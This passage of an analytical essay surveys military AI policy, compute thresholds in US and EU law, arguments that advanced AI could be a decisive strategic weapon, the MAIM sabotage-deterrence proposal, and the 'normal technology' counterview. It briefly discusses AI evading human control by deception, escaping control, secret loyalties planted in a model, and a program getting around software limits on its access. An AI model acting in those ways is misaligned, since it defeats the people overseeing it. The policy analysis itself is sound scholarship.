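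This prediction is nearly the opposite of Bostrom's, that a lead of a few months might be decisive. Ding and Dafoe have the better historical evidence, but it comes from a single technology, and they acknowledge that autonomy makes some AI systems unlike electricity. The war also complicates the submarine comparison, because it cut off the supply of German diesel-electric engines that Russia's submarines depended on.

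More importantly, the theory is about the combined effect of all the uses of a technology, so it is little help in judging how much harm the worst single use could do. Ding and Dafoe treat nuclear fission as narrow because its military uses were essentially limited to bombs, yet those bombs transformed strategy within a few years. Electricity never produced a weapon like that, but its history can't show whether AI could, even if AI is also a general-purpose technology.

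### Autonomy as a property of certain weapons

If AI is mostly an enabler, an army can deal with the danger of machines choosing whom to kill by making rules for particular weapons. The American rules came before most of this scholarship. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it but kept its central requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

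The directive requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before the armed forces field them. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Some systems are exempt from these approvals, such as operator-supervised systems that defend a base or crewed ship against missile attacks, which can leave no time for a decision about each target.

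Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the new version did not clarify what "appropriate" meant. CNAS (2023) explained that changing the phrase would have been significant because it was central to the American position in talks at the United Nations. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Defense Department website, called the whole update "a clarification, not a major change".

Both versions of the directive exclude autonomous capabilities in cyberspace. A program that broke into a hundred computer networks and chose its own targets therefore needed none of the six signatures required for a missile that picked its own target, although other military rules would have applied to it. The exclusion probably seemed minor in 2012, when such a program would have followed fixed instructions, but it left out the systems that would later do most to connect the view of AI as a weapon with the view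 of AI as an agent.

Even for physical weapons, officials and experts still don't agree on the definitions, which Tan (2026) argues for updating in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon revised its targeting guidance in April 2026 to foresee AI initiating actions while people monitor it. An official insisted that a person remained in the loop for critical decisions. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* adds that a presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reported that the defence secretary announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September.

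The UN talks were equally narrow, covering only "lethal autonomous weapons systems." Governments began them in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as booby traps and incendiary bombs. A formal group of government experts first met in 2017. In 2019 the treaty's members endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them.

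Much of the argument was over wording. Campaigners for a treaty wanted "meaningful human control", while the United States preferred to refer to human judgment. A commander can exercise judgment in deciding where and when to release a weapon even if nobody can call it back, whereas control suggests that somebody can. Because the Geneva group worked by consensus, any member could block a treaty, and there was none by the end of 2024. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly also voted 152 to four to ask the Secretary-General to collect states' views on autonomous weapons.

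The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was more ambitious. Congress created it in 2018, and its chairman was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. In its final report of March 2021, the commission called for armed forces that would be "AI-ready" by 2025, with better data, more technical training and a new academy for digital staff. These measures would also fit Ding and Dafoe's theory. But the commissioners wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in making advanced chips, a goal that suits a race for the lead. They thought that even a comparison with electricity understated AI's importance. They opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons because they doubted that Russia and China would comply, but they wanted nuclear powers to affirm that only people may authorise a nuclear launch.

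By then it was common to call this competition an arms race. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, objected to the term in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Scholars use it for rivals who build up weapons unusually fast in response to each other, but military AI took less than 1 percent of the American defence budget, and AI was not a weapon that anybody could stockpile and count. Scharre still thought the competition could be dangerous without a large increase in spending. Fear of falling behind could lead armies to field systems they hadn't properly tested, and faster machines on both sides could push combat beyond the speed at which people can control it.

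### Automation and nuclear stability

Nuclear deterrence was the clearest example of AI changing the balance of power without being a weapon itself. Deterrence between nuclear states depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. If each side is sure the other can retaliate, neither gains by striking first. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) examined how automation could upset this arrangement.

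A nuclear-armed state might automate its early warning or even its launch procedures. It might also put nuclear weapons on drones or torpedoes, which an enemy could hack or which could go astray. Horowitz and colleagues expected the states least confident of their second strike to accept the most dangerous forms of autonomy, because they fear they would otherwise be unable to retaliate at all. A dictator who fears a coup might also prefer machines because they can't take part in one.

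People may also trust a machine too much in a crisis, which is known as automation bias. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated that five American missiles were in flight. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported the warning as a false alarm. He was right, but another officer might have trusted the system. Horowitz and colleagues also saw benefits in automation, which can make equipment more reliable and process information faster, giving leaders more time to decide.

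Autonomy outside the nuclear forces could be just as disruptive. Missile submarines and mobile launchers survive because they are hard to find. Software that could track them by sifting through sensor data would threaten a state's second strike, even if it were a tool in Karnofsky's sense and only displayed their positions on a map. Horowitz and colleagues noted that the tracking would have to work in real time against many targets at once, which is difficult.

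They were mostly writing about older systems that follow hand-written rules. They judged the machine learning of 2019 too easy to fool and too unpredictable for nuclear operations, and expected cautious bureaucracies to avoid it. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement did not cover software that searches for submarines.

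### When governments began to regulate the model itself

Civilian law also began by regulating uses of AI. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 sorted systems by purpose, with strict rules for AI that helps select job applicants, for example, and few or none for spam filters. ChatGPT was harder to sort this way because the same model could write a poem, screen applicants or explain a virus, and its developer couldn't know in advance how a customer would use it. Lawmakers responded by adding rules for the model itself, regardless of how it was used.

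US President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, introducing a category called the "dual-use foundation model". A foundation model is trained on broad data, and developers can adapt it to many tasks. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 with a similar category, the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk".

| | Dual-use foundation model (US) | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk (EU) |
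|---|---|---|
| Generality | Trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works in many contexts | Does a wide range of distinct tasks competently and fits into many other products |
| Danger | Performs well, or could with easy changes, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health | Matches or exceeds the most advanced models, with harmful effects that can spread at scale |
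| Training compute | Above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences | Above 10^25 operations |
| Effect of crossing the threshold | The company reports its training, its security for the weights and its safety tests | The company notifies the Commission, which presumes the model belongs in the category unless the company shows otherwise |
| Further duties | None in the order's reporting rule | Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft |
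| Status | President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025 | Duties began in August 2025, with enforcement a year later |

The American definition gave three examples of dangerous tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets; and evading human control by deception. The drafters thus put the weapon view and the agent view into one legal category with the same reporting duty. They also counted a model as dangerous even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse, since users can often get around them.

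The EU's definition depends less on any particular weapon. It compares a model with the most advanced models of its time, so a model that qualified in 2024 could, in principle, no longer qualify by 2027. "Systemic" risk also covers harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole. The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold, and the criteria it must consider include the number of users, so a model could qualify because many businesses depend on it. This concern fits the view of AI as a tool and is closer to the regulation of large banks than to arms control. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

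### What training compute measures

Both governments needed a number that a company could calculate before anyone knew what its model could do. They chose training compute, the total number of additions and multiplications that training takes. For most language models a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and about four more to adjust the parameters.

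Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 training operations, above the European threshold but below the American one. GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations, far below both thresholds.

Compute has advantages as a legal test. It is roughly proportional to cost, so a high threshold exempts small companies. Suppose an advanced chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Reaching 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs nearly $140 million, while reaching 10^25 costs a tenth as much. A company can't spend that much by accident, and it can tell a regulator its plans before training begins. More compute had also generally produced more capable models.

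However, training compute is an imperfect measure of a model's danger, which depends on what the model can do. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations in late 2023 could be matched two years later with about 1.25 × 10^25, and a threshold fixed at 10^26 would miss the newer model. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. By the formula, its main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold, yet DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of leading American models.

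A developer can also improve a model after its main training run, or let it compute for longer before it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, did better on hard problems the longer it worked on them, and that extra computation does not count as training. The number of training operations is also a poor measure of a system's agency, which depends largely on the software around the model.

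A specialised model may be dangerous at a much smaller size, so the American order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. But no single lower threshold would be right for every specialised danger. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a state bill that also relied on a threshold of 10^26 operations, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

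Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that governments should use compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine, and should base the required safeguards on tests of the models themselves. Sara Hooker was more sceptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), because the link between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. The EU's rule is closer to Heim and Koessler's advice, since a company can contest the presumption and the Commission can consider factors other than compute. The rule still needs good tests of dangerous capabilities, which governments and AI companies were only beginning to develop.

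## 2024 to 2026: the case that advanced AI is a strategic weapon

American and European lawmakers treated a dangerous model as a hazard that its developer had to test and report. From 2024, several writers on national security went further, arguing that the country with the most advanced AI might be able to overpower every other country, including nuclear powers. Bostrom had argued much the same ten years earlier, but these writers addressed governments directly and named the United States and China as the likely contestants.

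Their argument has four steps:

1. AI systems will take over most of the work of AI research, which will then go much faster.
2. Whoever gets there slightly ahead of its rivals will soon be far ahead.
3. A large enough lead will produce weapons that rivals can't match, and perhaps a way to disarm them.
4. Governments that see this coming will race for the lead, steal it, or sabotage whoever has it.

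Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of this case in June 2024 in the essay series *Situational Awareness*. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, published their version in February 2025. In March, Mitre (2025) presented *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* to a Senate subcommittee, and Hendrycks and colleagues published *Superintelligence Strategy*.

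### From faster research to a decisive lead

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, one of the essays in the series, Aschenbrenner argues that automated researchers could compress ten years of algorithmic progress into less than one. He puts the gain at five or more orders of magnitude (a factor of at least 100,000) in "effective compute", which measures how much more computing power the old algorithms would need to get the same result. His forecast is unusual for its speed rather than the size of the gain, since a 100,000-fold gain over ten years is a factor of 3.2 a year, close to the 2.8 implied by Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed halves every eight months.

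Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research 100 times as fast as a person, nominally the equivalent of a million extra researchers. They suggest that even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. They call such fully automated research an "intelligence recursion", to distinguish it from the research people now do with AI's help.

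Aschenbrenner writes that the process might slow down because experiments need computing power, some tasks may still need people, and improvements get harder to find. He thinks none of these would stop it.

A small lead could grow once laboratories automate their research. Suppose two laboratories are six months apart, and each one's research becomes ten times faster on the day it automates its researchers. By the time the second laboratory does so, the first has made progress that would previously have taken five years. Its technological lead is then ten times as large, although the second laboratory will reach the same point six months later, unless the first has used its advantage by then.

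*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger version, in which the gap keeps growing because better AI also does better research. This version fails if progress levels off or if the follower can copy the leader's work. Aschenbrenner thought security at American AI companies was so poor that China could easily steal their algorithms, or the weights of an automated researcher, and then begin its own rapid improvement with less caution. By his own account, the American lead was worth little unless the companies became much harder to spy on.

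### From a lead to a weapon

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner's main evidence that a technological lead can be decisive is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in sensors, guided weapons and stealth. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks) could give the same advantage.

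The comparison leaves out several reasons the coalition won. Coalition aircraft bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground war began. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the technology worked so well partly because Iraqi troops made basic mistakes, such as preparing poor defensive positions, and that it would have achieved less against a skilled army. The coalition had also spent years building its weapons and training with them. A country that designs a revolutionary missile defence on its computers still has to manufacture it, and its rivals can see the factories being built.

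Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome even a nuclear deterrent. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage them, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that survived. He concedes that many kinds of friction might slow this down, but he thinks a lead of a few years would be ample.

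But a disarming strike has to be nearly perfect. Suppose the target has 100 submarines, launchers and silos, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one survives (1 − 0.99^100). To cut that risk to 1 percent, the attacker would need a 99.99 percent chance of destroying each one. A single surviving submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy several cities. The attacker also could not rehearse the strike against the real target. An attack on something the weapons share, such as the communications that carry a launch order, would not have to succeed against each weapon separately, which is why cyberweapons are so prominent in these scenarios.

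Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could wreck a rival's power grid or defeat its army, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A country with a "strategic monopoly" would also be safe from nuclear retaliation. Cyberweapons and advanced drones might be enough for subnuclear dominance, which would itself be a large change in the balance of power. A strategic monopoly would require far more from AI, something like the ability to find submarines anywhere in the ocean.

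### Three versions and five problems

The three versions differ most in what they recommend.

| | Aschenbrenner | Mitre | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | A lead of a few years will be decisive, and months may be enough | A decisive weapon is possible and worth planning for | A monopoly is possible, but rivals would probably prevent it |
| Greatest fear | A dictatorship gets there first | Governments misjudge each other and fight | One country tries for a monopoly or loses control of its AI |
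| Advice | Secure the laboratories, stay well ahead and spend part of the lead on safety | Follow the technology closely, experiment with it and prepare for surprises | Deter bids for dominance, keep chips and models from terrorists, and compete within those limits |

Mitre was the most cautious of them. He told the senators that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim couldn't retaliate in kind. It might shift the balance of power more gradually, for instance by favouring armies that search over armies that hide. It might teach amateurs to make a dangerous weapon, although he added that knowing how to build one isn't the same as building it. AGI might also act on its own, beyond anyone's control. And the race to build AGI might cause a war, because governments would act on guesses about what their rivals had.

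The weapon view covers only part of this list. An AI that acts for itself belongs to the agent view, and a gradual shift in power is what Ding and Dafoe would expect of a general-purpose technology. On that point, Mitre cited earlier work by Horowitz and said that the ability to adopt a technology had mattered more than being first to a breakthrough. If that holds for AI, a lead of a few months matters much less than Aschenbrenner thinks.

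Mitre also warned that progress on one problem could make another worse, according to a summary of his remarks in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). For example, a crash programme to build the wonder weapon first would protect a country from surprise but give its rivals reason to panic. Mitre therefore asked the government to prepare in ways that would be useful in most cases, including planning for what to do if China gets ahead or a system escapes control.

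### Who believes what

Amadori and colleagues collected public statements by experts and sorted them into three doctrines. Under the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds superintelligence gains overwhelming power over everyone else. Under the extinction doctrine, people lose control of it and probably die out. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work, but countries and economies remain recognisable. One of the four authors, Andrea Miotti, runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, but the paper quotes its sources at length, so readers can check the sorting.

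Aschenbrenner is the main source for the dominance doctrine. Yudkowsky, Bengio and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton appear under the extinction doctrine, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng appear under the replacement doctrine. Dominance, extinction and replacement correspond roughly to the weapon, agent and tool views, although the weapon view also covers terrorists, who want to do harm but have no prospect of ruling the world.

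Many people's views fall under more than one heading. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has endorsed a version of the dominance doctrine, writing that democracies might turn a temporary lead in AI into a lasting one. He has also put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, counting deliberate misuse, and described a future in which AI cures most diseases and nations continue to exist. These statements are compatible if he means them as possibilities. Hendrycks and colleagues supply much of the evidence for the dominance doctrine, yet they think a country that rushed into an intelligence recursion would most likely lose control of it.

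People who expect advanced AI to give its owners dominance and people who expect it to cause human extinction agree about how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will be. They disagree about whether its owners will be able to control it. The case for AI as a strategic weapon therefore has to assume, in addition to the four steps, that the owners can control the AI, because otherwise winning the race gains them nothing.

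Even a superintelligence that follows orders might not serve the country that paid for it. Amadori and colleagues point out that the few people in charge of it could use it to seize power at home, and that an engineer or a foreign hacker could give it a secret loyalty. Aschenbrenner worries about a dictator whose robot police never mutiny, but such police would also remove the threat of mutiny as a check on leaders in a democracy.

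### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues consider a country whose rival is close to superintelligence. The rival could lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dictate terms to everyone else. Either outcome threatens the country's survival, they argue, so it has reason to stop the project before it succeeds. A government thinking of starting such a project should foresee this and hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because neither would survive the retaliation.

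The threat is against the AI project rather than the population. A country can begin with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, bribing or blackmailing employees to corrupt the training data or using hackers to make the chips fail more often. If it needs to go further, it can openly attack a datacentre's cooling system or the power station that supplies it. The next step is missile strikes on the datacentre, and the last is threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary, and they suggest that governments improve their cyberattacks on AI projects so that they don't need missile strikes.

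To make such threats, each country must know what the other is doing and, above all, be able to tell a bid for superintelligence from a datacentre that answers customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues expect spies to gather much of this information, since one undiscovered flaw in an office messaging program or a phone would expose most AI companies. They also propose using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. In time, an AI might inspect a rival's code and report only whether it complied with the rules, without revealing any secrets.

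The red line is an aggressive bid for dominance, and the rival decides when someone has crossed it. The most obvious sign would be an intelligence recursion, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to turn a lead into a monopoly or end in a loss of control. Ordinary commercial AI is supposed to be safe from attack.

Deterrence might hold because a single successful saboteur is enough to stop a project. If three rivals each have an independent 60 percent chance of disabling it, the project survives only 6.4 percent of the time (0.4^3). Each rival only needs to be able to sabotage the project, which is easier than building superintelligence, and none has to win the race or sign a treaty.

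To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments tell each other which kinds of attack they regard as more serious than others, so that nobody mistakes a hacked cooling system for the start of a war. They also recommend that governments build datacentres far from cities, keep large stocks of chips away from terrorists, and agree not to fortify their projects. The precedent for such an agreement is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that both remained vulnerable. The standoff is supposed to last only until governments can verify each other's projects well enough to proceed safely.

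### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

A country that tries to gain a monopoly on power and fails would lose only a research project under MAIM, whereas under mutual assured destruction it would be destroyed. If the monopoly is worth 100 times what the project costs, even a 6.4 percent chance of success is worth more than six times the cost, and a government that cares only about the average outcome should keep trying after each failure. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that the saboteurs may escalate to wider attacks, which would make failure more damaging. But then the possibility of war is the main deterrent, and the threat of sabotage to the project adds little.

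A government could also try to protect its datacentres by burying them. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that burying a datacentre would take three to five times as long as building it on the surface and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage it during construction, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in afterwards. This is a good reply to the idea of shielding datacentres from missiles, but it is weaker against a project that spreads its training over many ordinary sites, or one that has already finished training and hidden copies of the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that AI development may need less centralisation in the far future.

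Training runs often fail without any sabotage, and Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage because it hides the saboteur. But an attack that looks like an accident doesn't warn anybody. If governments instead make it known that they are ready to sabotage each other, every unexplained failure will look like an attack, and a government might consider retaliating because a company's chips overheated.

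Others would prefer a treaty to stop dangerous development. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt, arguing that armies want the capabilities it would forbid and that nobody could verify compliance. Aschenbrenner also argues that treaties would be unstable, since either side could break away and win within months. Yet MAIM requires much of the same verification, because a country that can't tell a forbidden project from a permitted one doesn't know when to strike. MAIM's advantage over a treaty is that governments can still act when they remain suspicious.

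Hendrycks and colleagues also object to plans like Aschenbrenner's. They consider an American project to build superintelligence in a desert compound, modelled on the Manhattan Project. They argue that satellites would spot it, that many of the best researchers available to staff it would be Chinese citizens, and that China wouldn't wait quietly for the result. Aschenbrenner's answer, which Amadori and colleagues quote, is to offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. China would get a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting limits on its own AI.

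That deal faces a commitment problem, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. A country that is about to become much stronger can't guarantee that it will keep its promises once it no longer needs to, so a declining rival may prefer to fight while it still can. Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China either doesn't notice that it is losing or trusts the United States more after losing than before. But governments have often passed up such chances to attack. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

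### How far the nuclear comparison goes

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz found that scholars usually justify the comparison by pointing to features the two technologies share, such as dual use and the scale of potential harm. But much of what they take from the comparison doesn't require the technologies to be closely alike. They borrow ideas about deterrence and arms races, look for mistakes to avoid, and cite the bold plans of the 1940s to show that governments once took such plans seriously.

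Several of those mistakes bear on the case for AI as a weapon. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, apparently because it thought the plan would preserve the American lead. According to a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz discusses, the superpowers agreed on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons only after each could destroy the other. The deal Aschenbrenner suggests, which one side would offer from a position of overwhelming strength, looks more like the Baruch Plan than the later treaty.

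The philosopher Toby Ord, another of Hatz's sources, studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. He concludes that the main ideas behind advanced AI would leak even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos, and that rivals would stay close behind. If he is right, a government can't count on gaining two years for safety work by locking down its laboratories. The leaks would also make a monopoly harder to win.

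AI differs from nuclear weapons first in who owns it. Governments built the bomb, whereas private companies build AI and want to sell it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) take this point from the former diplomat Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They add that AI is digital, while bombs need large physical plants, and that AI changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. A thief also gains more from AI, since stolen model weights are a finished product that needs only chips to run.

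Nuclear weapons inspectors can also measure radiation. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts built a detector that could tell the two apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off, so inspectors didn't have to open either missile. Fujimoto and Benz know of no similar test for AI. Researchers are trying to read a model's workings directly, but their methods don't yet give results that experts would generally accept. Some works Hatz reviews suggest counting chips instead, because chips are physical and few companies can make them. But chips give off no radiation, and counting them shows how much computing a country can do, not what it uses that computing for.

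Other countries can also detect a nuclear test. In 1949, an American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet bomb within days. Hiroshima had already shown what the weapon could do. Experts have no similar agreement about the risks of AI, as several works in Hatz's review point out. A laboratory could automate its research without outsiders detecting it, and its own staff might not be sure when it had happened.

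More basically, MAIM is supposed to discourage development, while the doctrine it copies, mutual assured destruction, discouraged countries from using nuclear weapons and did not stop Britain, France and China from developing them. MAIM's closer precedents are therefore attacks on nuclear programmes, including one that Hendrycks and colleagues mention, the Stuxnet program. Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran went on enriching uranium. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein began a larger and more secret weapons programme, according to research by the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer. Both cases suggest that sabotage delays development, and that it may lead a country to make its next attempt in secret, which rivals will find harder to observe.

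### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

By 2026 there was some evidence on the claim that the rest of the case depends on. Anthropic reported in September that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading the work, and it has a commercial interest in reporting high numbers, but generous ratings alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise.

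Amdahl's law, which Gwern applied to human supervisors, gives a rough limit on how much Claude could speed up research by leading a quarter of the work. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). AI would have to eliminate half of the time to double the speed, and nine-tenths to increase it tenfold. These figures are only a guide, because Claude also helps with work that people lead and its own share takes some time. They are consistent with another Anthropic finding, that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's rate of progress.

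The argument also requires a self-sustaining feedback loop. Suppose a 10 percent improvement in AI speeds up research, which soon yields a further improvement of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The total approaches 20 percent. If each improvement instead leads to one at least as large, the process accelerates without further help from people. In general, when each gain produces another g times its size, the total is 1 / (1 − g) times the first gain if g is below 1, and has no limit if g is 1 or more. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining.

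AI is therefore contributing to its own development, but not yet in the way Aschenbrenner's argument requires. This could change quickly. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the total gain rises from two to ten times the first improvement, and a small further rise, to 1, would make the process run away. The three bottlenecks Aschenbrenner named might also keep g below 1 for a long time. Nobody has a good way to tell from the present figures which will happen, because a process just below the threshold looks much like one that will never reach it.

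Anthropic's figures also make the red line in MAIM harder to draw. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish between AI that assists research and AI that does all of it. At Anthropic, AI's share of research rose from almost nothing to 26 percent in six months, with people still in charge and no single day on which research became automated. A rival that waits for full automation may be too late, but if it strikes at 26 percent, it would be attacking a company that was still developing products much as its competitors do.

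Governments have so far reacted less strongly than the argument predicts. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the blogger Dubach found Aschenbrenner's forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner expected national security to drive the response, but Dubach points to commercial deals and looser export controls. This may mean that governments don't believe AI is a decisive weapon, or don't believe it yet. In either case, successful covert sabotage would leave little public evidence.

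Pruet, Makanju and two colleagues at OpenAI (2026) interviewed senior national security officials for a paper published in February. They report uncertainty about the technology so deep that it allows "radically different, and often incompatible, visions of the security landscape". This uncertainty makes deterrence harder to rely on. If one government thinks it is training a better office assistant and another thinks it is watching a bid for world domination begin, the first won't know what to refrain from, and the second may think it has already made that clear.

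## 2025 and 2026: the case that AI will stay a tool or can be built as one

People who call advanced AI a tool may mean either that it will stay one or that it can be built as one. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that AI will stay under human control, because people adopt technology slowly and decide how much to let it do. Bengio, Aguirre and the physicist Max Tegmark fear that companies will lose control of AI, and they want them to build a different kind. This redesign is mostly unnecessary if the forecast is right and may be urgent if it is wrong, but someone still has to show that it works.

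### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages that run at different speeds. Invention produces a new method, and innovation turns it into products. People and firms then adopt the products, and organisations, habits and laws slowly change to suit them. A laboratory can speed up invention without speeding up the later stages. In World Bank slides with the same title, Narayanan used programming as an example. The language model is the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and the last stage would be extremely personalised software.

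Safety concerns slow the later stages most. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most rely on decades-old statistical methods, largely because complex models are harder to check. A sepsis-prediction tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors already suspected.

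Practice is also slower in the real world. AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but the process took more than two decades because a crash can kill somebody.

Even where mistakes do little harm, many people try AI without using it much. About 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that ChatGPT had offered "thinking" models for almost a year before even 1 percent of its users chose one on a given day.

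### Capability, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities may grow indefinitely, but they deny that its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings, must grow with them. A program may know how to run a bank, but it can't move any money until somebody gives it access to an account. Such limits lie outside the program, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI from gaining power, whereas researchers who fear superintelligence tend to assume that it will gain power and try to ensure that it uses that power well.

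The distinction works well for a program that diagnoses cancer but badly for one that breaks into computers, because breaking in means getting access nobody granted. Most of the limits on what a program may do inside a bank are themselves software, which a program with this ability might get around.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI alone will do much better than people who use AI, except at tasks such as chess where speed decides the result. They predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction is hard to test. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a study they discuss, measured persuasion partly by whether people would give up a £20 bonus to charity, and they object that people often give to charity willingly. Their objection is fair,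 but researchers can't ethically try to persuade people to seriously harm themselves, so better evidence may be slow to come.

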